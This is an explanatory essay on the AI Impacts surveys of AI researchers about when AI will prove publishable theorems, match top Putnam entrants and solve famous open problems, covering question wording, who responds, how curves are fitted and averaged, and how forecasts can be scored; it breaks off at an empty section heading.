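# Expert Surveys on When AI Will Match Human Research Mathematicians

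## The AI Impacts surveys and the mathematical tasks they ask about

Since 2016 the research project AI Impacts has asked published AI researchers when machines will be able to do particular tasks, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, in which the combined forecast was an even chance that AI systems would routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22 years, or by about 2045. Of the 39 tasks in the survey, only solving a famous open problem in mathematics had a later forecast.

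Three of the 22 years have now passed, and there is some reason to suspect that researchers' dates are too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions by AI researchers, company leaders and superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record in earlier forecasting tournaments) with 18 months of actual progress. He found that the researchers did better than the superforecasters but still expected AI to move more slowly than it did. His comparison covered AI in general, so the result doesn't directly apply to proving theorems. Whether 2045 is also too late depends on what achievement the respondents had in mind. The question contained words such as "routinely" and "autonomously", so it is unclear whether a given proof by an AI system would count. The date was also calculated, and may not match any respondent's own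 estimate.

### The four surveys

AI Impacts calls the series the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Katja Grace writes on the AI Impacts blog that she has led it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352, 738 and 2,778 respondents for the first three rounds. The fourth survey went out in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that this survey received 2,052 replies, of which the analysts kept 1,580 after removing those from people invited by mistake.

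Before the AI Impacts surveys, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed experts about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which describes the 2016 AI Impacts survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) made this definition more demanding. They noted that the easier standard should produce earlier dates, other things being equal, so the two projects' dates are not directly comparable.

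### What counts as reaching a milestone

Two recurring questions in the surveys concern AI as a whole. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, the 2023 questionnaire told respondents to ignore work in which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone would use them. The HLMI question also told respondents to assume that human science continues without major disruption. Although the two definitions look nearly equivalent, the 2023 respondents put FAOL almost seventy years after HLMI.

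Neither definition is much help to someone interested in mathematics. HLMI covers every task, so a machine that was better at mathematics than every living mathematician but could not wire a house would not qualify. The 2023 questionnaire named four individual occupations, but mathematician was not one of them: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. The survey's information on mathematics comes from its questions about tasks, in which respondents estimate when AI will reach each of a set of specific achievements.

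Respondents estimated when each of these tasks would become "feasible". AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in under a year, if the laboratory chose to. Respondents were to disregard whether any laboratory would make that choice.

A task can therefore become feasible before any system has performed it, because the laboratories may be working on something else. Someone checking a forecast can't conclude from the lack of a demonstration that a task is not yet feasible, though a successful demonstration does show that it is. The definition of feasible also sets no limit on cost. HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than people, but a theorem-proving system could satisfy the wording of the mathematical tasks even if the computing for each result were extremely expensive.

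### What a 50% year is

The figure of 22 years comes from a curve based on respondents' estimates. Each respondent in 2023 saw four of the 39 tasks, so each task received around 250 estimates. For each task, the respondent provided three pairs of a year and a probability. Half the respondents were given dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated the probability that the task would be feasible by then. The other half were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated how many years it would take for the task to be feasible with each probability.

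The analysts then fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three points to show how that person's probability rises over time. They averaged these curves to get the pooled forecast. The 50% year is the year in which the pooled forecast reaches 50%.

Averaging forecasts can hide sharp disagreement. Suppose that only two people answered, and one gave a task a 90% chance of being feasible within ten years while the other gave it 10%. The pooled forecast at ten years would be 50%, although neither person chose a number near that. The pooled forecast also puts as much probability before the 50% year as after it, so "22 years" does not mean that researchers expect nothing before 2045. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that both the fitting and the averaging depend on the analyst's judgement.

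### The three mathematical tasks

The first task is to perform "as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition". The Putnam is an annual contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, with twelve problems in two three-hour sittings. Respondents read that the problems have known solutions but are hard even for the best young mathematicians. The question did not specify how many people count as the best entrants, so a respondent could reasonably have had in mind either matching the top scorer in a strong year or the easier task of placing in the top five or ten.

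The second task, the one with the 22-year figure, requires a system to come up with theorems of its own and prove them "routinely and autonomously". The theorems have to be good enough for top mathematics journals "today". The system must therefore decide what is worth proving, and it must produce proofs regularly without a mathematician steering it. The results must meet the standard of the top journals, which is well above that of journals in general. The word "today" ties that standard to the time of the survey, so the bar does not rise if machines later fill the journals with good theorems.

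Both tasks appeared in the same words in 2016, and a third was added in 2023. In the third task, the system receives a list of "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics" and must "solve one without more input from humans". The question's examples of what might be on the list were the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars in 2000, and a collection called *Unsolved Problems on Mathematics for the 21st Century*. Solving any one problem is enough, so the task is only as hard as the easiest problem on the list. Respondents who pictured the Riemann hypothesis were therefore predicting a rather different event from those who pictured a lesser-known problem from the collection.

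### How a competition differs from research

The people who set a competition problem know the answer and have made sure that a student can reach it with undergraduate mathematics in the time available. An entrant who is stuck can therefore rely on there being a short solution that uses tools they have probably met. Graders mark the scripts against solutions they already have. Entrants go from reading the problem to handing in an answer within hours.

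A research mathematician has none of these assurances. The statement may be false, or it may be true but beyond every known method. Someone may also have proved it decades ago in a paper few people have read. Work on a single theorem can take months or years, and much of that time goes into failed attempts.

The mathematician first has to choose a question, and the choice matters as much as the proof. Many true statements remain unproved because nobody cares about them. The mathematicians who referee a paper for a journal check the argument and judge whether the result is new and interesting enough for that journal. A top journal will reject a correct proof of a dull theorem. The publishable-theorem task therefore tests, as competitions do not, whether the solver can choose a question that other mathematicians find interesting.

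The Putnam is probably the easiest of the three tasks, but it is less clear that solving a famous open problem is harder than routinely proving publishable theorems. In the open-problem task, people have already chosen the questions, an answer would clearly be important, and the system needs to succeed only once. In the publishable-theorem task, each result can be far more modest than the solution of a prize problem, but the system must find its own questions and keep succeeding. A system with great technical power but poor judgement about what is interesting could therefore solve a famous problem and still fail to produce publishable theorems routinely, while one with good judgement and moderate power could do the reverse.

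### Formal proof

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose mixed with symbols, and they leave out steps that an expert reader can fill in. A formal proof is written in a computer language, such as Lean, so that a program can check every step.

To prove on paper that the sum of two even numbers is even, it is enough to call the numbers 2*m* and 2*n* and observe that their sum is 2(*m* + *n*). In a formal proof, the author also has to define an even number as twice some whole number, name *m* + *n* as the whole number that works for the sum, and justify rewriting 2*m* + 2*n* as 2(*m* + *n*) by a rule the system already accepts. Automation can fill in part of this, but the program still checks the complete argument and rejects it if a step is missing. Formalizing a research paper can take a great deal of extra work, because every step the author thought too obvious to write down has to be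 included.

Formal proof is attractive for AI systems because they can produce long arguments that look convincing but contain an error deep inside. A checking program finds the error without taking up a referee's time. However, the program confirms only that the proof establishes the statement as someone typed it. If that person mistranslated the original conjecture into Lean, the proof will pass the check but prove a different theorem. The program also does not assess whether the theorem was worth proving.

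None of the three survey tasks requires a formal proof. A formal proof would come close to settling whether an AI had completed the open-problem task, provided that experts agreed on how the problem was translated into formal language. For the publishable-theorem task, it would show that the theorem was correct, but not whether it met referees' other criteria.

### What the short labels leave out

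Respondents were given the full task descriptions, but most readers see the results in a chart, whose short labels leave out conditions that the forecasts depend on.

| Task | Label in 2016 | Label in 2023 | What is missing or altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam entrants | "Putnam Math Competition" | "Win Putnam Math Competition" | The full task asks for a performance equal to the best, not a win |
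| Prove publishable theorems | "Math Research" | "Prove and generate math theorems publishable in top journals" | "Routinely and autonomously" is missing from both; the 2016 label also omits the journals and the choice of theorems |
| Solve an open problem | Not asked | "Long unsolved math problem" | The list to pick from; no further human input |

The 2016 label for the second task, "Math Research", is the most misleading. Grace and colleagues wrote that they chose tasks for the 2016 chart that a short label could describe accurately, but this label is both too broad and too weak. It is too broad because research in mathematics also includes framing definitions, building theories, finding counterexamples and explaining results to other people, none of which is in the task. It is too weak because many working mathematicians never publish in a top journal, let alone routinely, so the task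 demands more than an ordinary research career does.

The 2023 label is better, and Grace and colleagues warn beneath their main chart that the task descriptions are summaries and refer readers to an appendix for the full versions. In the body of the paper, though, they describe the 22-year task only as proving theorems publishable in top journals, without mentioning doing so routinely or autonomously, or choosing what to prove.

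If a mathematician picked a question and an AI system answered it with a correct proof that a top journal accepted, anyone who knew only the short version would say that the 2023 forecast had come true two decades early. But this evidence would not be enough to satisfy the full wording, because a human chose the theorem and the system succeeded only once. Readers could make a similar mistake with the open-problem label. If a team of experts spent weeks suggesting approaches and discarding bad ones until the system solved a prize problem, a long-unsolved problem would have been solved, but with human help that the question ruled out.

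## Who is asked, who answers, and whether they are the right experts

AI Impacts invites people to take its survey if they have recently published at a leading AI conference or in a leading AI journal. It does not select them for their knowledge of mathematics or for a record of accurate forecasts, so someone who estimates when AI will prove publishable theorems may work on speech recognition or self-driving cars. Most of the people it invites never reply.

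### From 21,800 names to 250 estimates

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* or at any of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI). Machine-learning researchers publish most of their work at conferences such as these. The team found email addresses for 20,066 people, but 1,607 addresses failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

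To test whether payment would raise the response rate, the team first offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to a pilot group of 5% of the addresses, and offered nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. The survey took about 16 minutes. All the invited authors received an announcement beforehand and at least four reminders, which probably made a large difference. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 defense of the survey's methods, Katja Grace reports that the 2022 invitations had a response rate of 8–9% before several reminders raised it to about 17%.

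The invitation deliberately described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", because an email that mentioned human extinction or the date of human-level AI might have attracted people who already had strong views on those subjects. Recipients could still work out more, because the email named some of the researchers and their institutions and linked to earlier surveys. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything, and 95% of the rest reached the end.

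The survey assigned each respondent's four tasks at random, which prevented people with a special interest in mathematics from choosing the mathematical questions. But it also meant the theorem question went to people with no particular knowledge of theorems.

With about 250 estimates per task, chance can move the pooled probability for a given year by up to about six percentage points in either direction. This can shift the 50% year substantially when respondents disagree widely. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 answers on publishable theorems from respondents who had estimated a number of years. The averages were almost identical, but the confidence interval for the difference extended about seven years in either direction, so opinion could have shifted by several years without showing up in this comparison.

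### How the four rounds compare

The invitation list has grown since 2016, and the response rate has fallen.

| Survey | People invited | Number invited | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | A random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML | About 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
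| 2024 | Authors at top AI venues | 19,874 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | About 10% |

The 2022 survey went to only half the authors because the team shared its address list with another project. The change from two venues to six in 2023 seems to have had little effect on the mathematical forecasts, although it could have made the results harder to compare with earlier ones. In the 2023 data, estimates from authors at the two original conferences differed from other authors' estimates by less than a tenth of a year for both the Putnam and publishable theorems.

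The 2024 figures come from press reports. The 472 replies from people invited by mistake made up 23% of the total. If those people replied at the same rate as everyone else, more than 4,000 invitations were mistakes. AI Impacts describes the 2024 survey as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but its own 2023 survey had far more respondents.

A response rate of 15% is not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median of 26% but indicated that a survey with more than 20,000 invitations should expect about 10%. AI Impacts compares its 2023 survey with one by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had 53% more respondents but a response rate of 4%. The FAQ criticizes that survey for apparently excluding 20% of its completed responses. The 2024 AI Impacts survey excluded a slightly larger share, though removing people who should not have been invited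 is easier to justify than removing eligible respondents.

### What the bias check can and cannot rule out

A survey with a normal response rate can still be misleading. If people who expect rapid progress are more willing to take a 15-minute survey about the future of AI, the pooled forecast will be too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

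Grace and colleagues compared random samples of 369 people who responded in 2023 and 589 who did not. They used public information to estimate each person's gender, region, citation count, PhD start year and sector (industry or academia). People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, which implies that about 10% of those invited from industry replied, compared with 15% of everyone invited. The rate for women was also about 10%. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

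A low response rate in one group distorts the forecast only if that group would have answered differently from the others. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. They made up about 39% of the respondents in that comparison, and would have made up about 46% if they had responded at the average rate. I estimate roughly that including the missing people would move the HLMI forecast less than a year earlier.

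Most of the other characteristics had no statistically significant relationship with the HLMI forecasts, but some of the groups were small. When the team divided respondents into four groups by number of citations, each group had 53 to 63 people. The answers varied so much that groups of this size could differ by several years without the difference being statistically significant.

The check makes it unlikely that an imbalance in region or gender is seriously distorting the HLMI date, but it can't detect differences of opinion between people with similar backgrounds. For example, it would not distinguish a doctoral student who finds AI forecasts fascinating from one at the same university, with a similar publication record, who thinks they are worthless and deletes the email. Such differences could matter a lot, since 85% of the people invited did not reply. If respondents gave a 50% chance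 that AI could do a task by some year and non-respondents would have given 40%, the average for the whole group would be about 42%.

AI Impacts has some evidence that enthusiasts did not dominate the responses. Only 7.6% of respondents said that they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Even if all of them were certain that a task would be feasible by a year for which the pooled forecast was 50%, removing them would lower that forecast only to 46%. However, the views of people who did not respond remain unknown.

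In 2024 AI Impacts included a link that people could use to explain why they were declining, but only 12 of the nearly 20,000 people on its list did so. Two of the 12 said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. The FAQ suggests a better test: paying some people much more than $50 and measuring the effect. If the larger payment persuaded more reluctant people to answer and their forecasts were similar to everyone else's, there would be less reason to worry about those who still did not reply.

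### Researchers at the frontier labs

The survey probably under-represents researchers at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Grace and colleagues did not report how many of their respondents worked at these companies. Their "industry" category would include both an OpenAI researcher and someone who works on fraud detection at a bank.

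Researchers at the labs are probably underrepresented. The sample includes only people who published at one of the six venues in the relevant year, and the labs keep some of their most important work private. Lab researchers who do qualify belong to industry, and the best known are also highly cited. Both groups had low response rates. A $50 payment is also unlikely to persuade someone with a very high salary to respond.

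This shortage probably has little effect on the pooled forecast. If frontier-lab researchers made up 3% of the people who should be in the sample, and none of them replied, including them all could change the pooled probability for any year by at most three percentage points. The greater loss is that readers cannot see these researchers' views separately. Some of them have seen how unreleased systems perform on difficult mathematics, which other respondents can only guess at. But their employers benefit when people expect rapid progress, and the researchers themselves may be too optimistic about work they have devoted their careers to. Ideally, a survey would report their answers separately so that readers could compare them with other researchers' answers.

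### The late publication of the 2024 survey

The results of the December 2024 survey took 21 months to appear. Those of the 2023 survey appeared as a preprint after about three months and in a journal in October 2025. The FAQ's reason for releasing results before a journal has accepted them is that AI surveys are "much more interesting sooner than later".

In the forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked for surveys from 2024 or 2025. Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the results of her 2024 survey should be out soon. Three months later, the FAQ still described them as "coming soon". In the meantime, writers had to keep using the old figures, and in April 2026 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still quoted the HLMI forecast from 2023.

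The delay makes the near-term forecasts much less useful. If someone said in December 2024 that a task would take two years, the predicted date was only three months away when the results came out. Readers could check the prediction but had little time to prepare. They may also mistake the results for the opinions of researchers in 2026, even though the respondents had seen none of the progress of 2025 or 2026. Anyone comparing the survey with later achievements should count from the date people answered.

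### Whether AI researchers are the right people to ask

AI researchers know how current systems work and which approaches their colleagues are trying next. To predict when AI will be able to do the mathematical tasks, they would also need to know how hard the mathematics is, and few of them are research mathematicians. Someone who builds language models may have a good idea of how quickly scores on competition problems are rising, but little idea of how much harder it is to prove a theorem that a top journal would accept. Mathematicians are likely to know the mathematics better but AI less well, so surveys of mathematicians are a useful comparison but not an obvious replacement.

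Many respondents were also fairly new to their subject, with a median of five years in the area of AI where they had worked longest. Grace and colleagues found no significant relationship between time in the field and HLMI forecasts, though the groups compared had only 36 to 65 people each.

Researchers may also tend to think that their own work will be especially hard to automate. When the survey asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be fully automatable, the most common answers fell under "Computer and Mathematical", a category that includes much of what the respondents do themselves. Of the four occupations the survey named, they also put AI researcher last, after surgeon. They may be right, since they know the difficulties of their own work best, but they may also have underestimated difficulties in other occupations that outsiders miss.

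Knowing a subject may also not make someone good at predicting it. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that subject experts have often forecast poorly, and cite two works. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. These experts did no better than crude rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, and generally did worse. Specialists were hardly more accurate than well-informed people from other fields. In *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (2021), Savage, Davis and colleagues note that many predictions of the cost and performance of new technologies have been inaccurate and overconfident. They propose combining the judgements of technical experts with those of people who understand policy and how technologies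 spread.

The work on technology is closer to the AI Impacts survey than Tetlock's is, because many political events depend on the decisions of a few leaders. Even so, the proposal by Savage and colleagues would probably help less here, because the AI Impacts questions are only about feasibility, which makes knowledge of how technologies spread less relevant. Overconfidence is still a concern. Forecasters can correct it if they regularly learn how accurate they were, but someone who predicts an event 22 years away has to wait a long time to find out.

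The 2023 data also suggest that some respondents were not used to working with probabilities. About 200 people gave at least one set of answers in which the chance that a milestone had been reached fell over time, which is impossible. The analysts removed these answers.

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that the respondents' predictions are not a reliable guide to what will happen. They argue that there is no established method for forecasting AI, so people should combine several imperfect kinds of evidence, including trends in past progress, economic models and the judgements of professional forecasters. They think AI researchers' knowledge of the technology puts them among the people best placed to make an educated guess. They add in the FAQ that governments cannot avoid relying on guesses, because any decision to regulate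 a technology or leave it alone assumes something about its future.

The team also points out that the average of many poor predictions can be fairly accurate. This works when people make different mistakes. If 250 respondents were each wrong by about ten years, some too early and some too late, most of the errors would cancel and the average could be within a year of the truth. If all 250 gave a date ten years too late, the average would be just as late, and a larger survey would not help.

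There is some evidence of a shared error. In Todd's comparison, AI researchers as a group had expected slower progress than occurred, although superforecasters had done worse. The superforecasters may since have changed their expectations more than the experts have. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, and experts expected this by 2030.

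## How answers are turned into a date and how a date can be scored

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys typed numbers into text boxes and never saw the curves that analysts fitted to those numbers. The details of those curves matter when judging a forecast, because two forecasts with the same 50% year can differ greatly on the chance of an early success.

### Fitting a curve to each person's answers

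Half the respondents answered fixed-years questions with probabilities, and the other half answered fixed-probabilities questions with numbers of years. These answers can't be averaged directly, so the analysts turn each person's answers into a curve that gives a probability for every year, then average the curves. Dropping one group would shift the result, because fixed-years questions produce later dates than fixed-probabilities questions do.

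Every round of the survey has used the gamma distribution for this. Its cumulative curve is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫ xᵏ⁻¹ e⁻ˣ dx, with x running from 0 to t/θ

where F(t) is the probability that the task is feasible within t years. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The analysts choose the other two numbers, k and θ, separately for each respondent.

The scale, θ, stretches the curve along the time axis, so doubling θ doubles the number of years it takes to reach any given probability. The shape, k, controls how tightly the probability clusters around one period. When k is 1, a task that is not yet feasible has the same chance of becoming feasible in each new year. When k is above 1, that chance starts near zero and grows, which makes the curve S-shaped. When k is below 1, the chance is highest at the start.

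For each respondent, the analysts choose the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the respondent's three probabilities and the curve's. Suppose someone gives 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%, which Adamczewski lists as the median answers in 2023. A curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 years fits these answers closely, giving probabilities of 10%, 50% and 88% at those times. Other people's answers fit less well, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can usually match only two points exactly.

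### Averaging the curves

The simplest gamma curve is the exponential, with k = 1. If a respondent's median is m years, the probability that the task is feasible within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/m). If only three people answered, all with exponential curves, and their medians were 5, 20 and 100 years, the pooled forecast for any year would be the average of their three probabilities.

| Years from the survey | Median of 5 years | Median of 20 years | Median of 100 years | Pooled forecast |
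|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 22% | 6% | 1% | 10% |
| 18 | 92% | 46% | 12% | 50% |
| 175 | Almost 100% | 99.8% | 70% | 90% |

The 50% year is therefore about 18 years away, close to the middle respondent's 20 years but far from the mean of the three medians, which is about 42. The mean is much later because an answer of 100 years adds 80 more years to the total than an answer of 20 would. In the pooled forecast, the person who answered 100 can only lower the probability for a given year, and by no more than a third.

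The pooled forecast is also much wider than it would be if the three people had agreed. If all of them had exponential curves with a median of 18 years, the average would reach 10% after 2.7 years and 90% after 60. With their actual medians, it reaches 10% after 1.8 years and 90% after 175. Disagreement alone accounts for the extra width. The person with the 5-year median contributes three quarters of the pooled probability at 1.8 years, and the person with the 100-year median accounts for nearly all of the remaining 10% at 175 years.

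Early probabilities in a pooled forecast can therefore come mainly from a confident minority. For example, when AI Impacts asked for the probability of FAOL within 20 years, the average answer was 12% but the median was 2%. At least half of those who answered put it at 2% or less, so the average alone could mislead a reader into thinking that most researchers considered FAOL a real possibility by 2043.

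The charts by Grace and colleagues can add to the confusion, because the narrow 95% confidence band around the pooled forecast shows how precisely the survey measured the average, not the range of opinion. Opinions vary so widely that, according to Adamczewski, a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

### Answers the analysts removed or changed

In 2023 the analysts had 17,793 sets of answers about tasks, occupations, HLMI and FAOL from 2,752 people. Before fitting curves, they removed 568 sets because they were incomplete and 555 because the probabilities fell over time. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues report that 196 people gave falling probabilities, but in the journal version they give the number as 196 in one passage and 206 in another. All the exclusion rules together removed at most 8% of the sets.

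Many of the people who gave falling probabilities had probably misread the question. Each probability should include the earlier periods. Suppose a respondent thinks a task has a 40% chance of becoming feasible in the first ten years, a 35% chance in the next ten and a 25% chance in the thirty after that. The correct answers are 40%, 75% and 100%. If the respondent treats the periods separately, they will enter 40%, 35% and 25%, and the analysts will catch the mistake because the probabilities fall.

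The analysts are less likely to catch this misreading if the separate probabilities happen to rise. Someone who enters 20%, 30% and 50% may mean exactly that, or cumulative probabilities of 20%, 50% and 100%. The analysts removed another 117 sets of answers that added up to 100%, but only where the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. Any remaining misreadings make the pooled forecast later than the respondents intended, though there is no way to know how many remain.

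Other changes were minor. If someone answered "2033" when the question asked for a number of years, the analysts changed it to 10. They also turned "<20" into 20.

Some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity", and in 2023 the analysts replaced these answers with 100 million years. The replacements would distort an average of years, but the analysts did not average years. For a 50% chance of FAOL, respondents gave a mean of about 784,000 years and a median of 70. A few answers of 100 million years are enough to produce a mean that large.

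Averaging probabilities avoids the problem, because the probability for someone who answers "never" is practically zero in any year of interest, whether the analysts enter 100 million years or a billion. The answer still affects the pooled forecast, especially at the later end. If the person with the 100-year median in the example had answered "never", the 50% year would move from about 18 years away to about 23, and the forecast could never rise above 67%, so it would have no 90% year.

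### How much the choice of method matters

Adamczewski recalculated the 2023 results with different curves and a different kind of average. He also replaced the original code, which analysts had to run by hand in an undocumented order. Anyone can use the new version for their own analysis, according to AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

His main complaint about the gamma curves is that some fit badly, and he blames the worst cases on the use of squared differences. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Squared differences treat this gap of ten percentage points the same as one between 50% and 60%, although the odds rise from 9 to 1 to roughly 7,000 to 1. He informally estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. Log loss, a measure that penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily,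 avoids the most extreme misfits.

Adamczewski also tried flexible curves that pass through all three of a respondent's points. Neither these curves nor the new measure of closeness changed the pooled forecast much. He says he does not fully understand why. Much of the reason is probably that most of the original fits were acceptable. It may also matter that the worst fits always missed the 10% or 90% point and never the 50% point.

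The choice of average has a larger effect. An analyst can take the median of the respondents' probabilities for each year instead of the mean. In the three-person example, the median forecast is the middle person's curve, which reaches 10% after 3 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 66. Its 50% year is almost the same as the mean forecast's, but its 10% and 90% years are much closer together. Adamczewski also found that the median forecast starts below the mean and later overtakes it for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations.

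His own headline forecast combines several changes, so readers need to be careful about what they attribute to each.

| Calculation | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues published 2116 as the 50% year for FAOL, slightly later than the date in Adamczewski's table.)

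Most of the shift in the last row from 2047 to 2073 in the 50% year for HLMI comes from treating HLMI and FAOL as two versions of one question and giving them equal weight, rather than from better statistics. When Adamczewski kept the two apart, his method produced 50% years very similar to the published ones. The earlier 80% year, 2103, must come mainly from using the median, because merging the two questions while still using the mean would have produced a date between 2110 and 2843.

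Neither the median nor the mean is clearly right. The median stops a few extreme answers from dominating, but it can shift sharply when opinion splits into two camps, as it did for FAOL in 2080 and 2100. If 51% of respondents think an event is almost impossible by some year and 49% think it is almost certain, the median is close to zero. If two people in every hundred then switch to the larger estimate, the median jumps to nearly 100%, while the mean moves only from about 49% to 51%. Adamczewski chose the median mostly for convenience and says his confidence that it is an improvement is "very low".

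He considered one more method, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. If two people give 1% and 10%, it produces about 3.2%, and if the first person says 0.1% instead, it falls to 1.0%. The ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%. But a single probability of exactly zero can make the geometric mean zero however many people disagree, and many of the fitted curves were practically at 0% or 100%. He therefore could not use the method without first deciding how far to trim the extreme answers, and that decision would largely determine the result.

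The 22-year forecast for publishable theorems is therefore unlikely to depend much on the gamma curve. Judging by HLMI and FAOL, using the median might not move it far either, but it would probably lower the chance of success in the first few years. That chance matters more than the 50% year for checking the forecast after only three years.

### Scoring a date

If an event with a 50% year of 2045 happens in 2026, the forecast may have been poor, but the early date doesn't prove it, because the forecast gave some probability to the first three years. To judge how surprising the event is, a reader needs the pooled probability for the date it happened.

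The 50% year alone does not determine how much probability a forecast gives to an early event. In the three-person example, the pooled forecast has a 50% year of 18 and gives the event a 15% chance within three years. A single exponential curve with a median of 18 gives it 11%. A gamma curve with the same median but k = 4, which suits someone who is sure that several obstacles remain, gives it about 0.4%. An event in the third year would be a mild surprise under the pooled forecast but a serious failure for the gamma forecast. This is a good reason to publish at least two points from a pooled forecast, as Adamczewski recommends.

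The usual way to score a probability for a particular date is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event has happened by that date and 0 if it hasn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The 2023 survey's pooled forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. The forecast's score will be (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if HLMI has not arrived by then and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it has.

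The Brier score rewards people for stating what they believe. Someone who believes there is a 10% chance and says so can expect an average score of 0.09. Exaggerating to 0% or hedging to 20% would worsen the expected score to 0.10.

A score for one event is very weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. A person who correctly gives 10% to each of ten unrelated events should expect one of them to happen, and will score 0.81 on that one. Judged by that event alone, an accurate forecaster would look bad. The same problem arises when people check an AI survey by listing the tasks that AI has already done, because the list leaves out tasks that were given a low probability and have not been done. A fair test scores every task in the survey at a chosen date.

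It is also hard to know when to enter a 0 for the AI Impacts tasks, because a task can be feasible before anyone has demonstrated it. Counting every undemonstrated task as a 0 would make forecasts of late dates look more accurate than they were.

An event that happens early can still be evidence against a forecast, and the strength of that evidence depends on the rival forecast. Suppose one forecast gave an event a 10% chance of happening by a certain date and a rival gave it 50%. If the event happens by then, it was five times as likely under the rival. Someone who had trusted both forecasts equally should now favor the rival by five to one, which is a substantial change but falls well short of refuting the first forecast.

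### Surprises with a common cause

Now suppose three events happen, and the first forecast gave each a 10% chance while the rival gave each 50%. If the events are independent, the first forecast gave all three together a chance of one in a thousand and the rival gave them one in eight, so the evidence favors the rival by 125 to one.

However, if a single cause produces all three events, they happen together or not at all. The chance of all three is then the same as the chance of any one of them, which is 10% under the first forecast and 50% under the rival. Seeing all three therefore favors the rival by five to one, the same as seeing only one.

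Real cases usually fall between these extremes. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a breakthrough in how AI systems reason. Each of three tasks has an 82% chance of becoming feasible by a certain date with the breakthrough, and a 2% chance without it. Each task then has a 10% chance overall, as before, but the chance of all three is about 5.5%, or one in eighteen. Even if a forecaster's probabilities were all correct, all three tasks would arrive early about 55 times as often as they would if the tasks were independent.

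The mathematical survey tasks probably depend on many of the same advances. A training method that improves long chains of reasoning could help a system with Putnam problems, publishable theorems and famous open problems at the same time. It might also help with several survey tasks outside mathematics, such as writing a machine-learning paper. If AI managed many of these tasks earlier than the respondents predicted, all within the same two or three years, counting each one as a separate failure by the respondents would be a mistake.

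A shared error among the respondents would have the same effect. If AI researchers in 2023 generally underestimated how quickly reasoning would improve, every forecast that depended on reasoning would be too late. A long list of tasks achieved earlier than forecast might reflect that one misjudgment, and we could learn little from it about their forecasts for tasks that depend on something else, such as folding laundry or wiring a house.

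## How the wording of a question changes the answer

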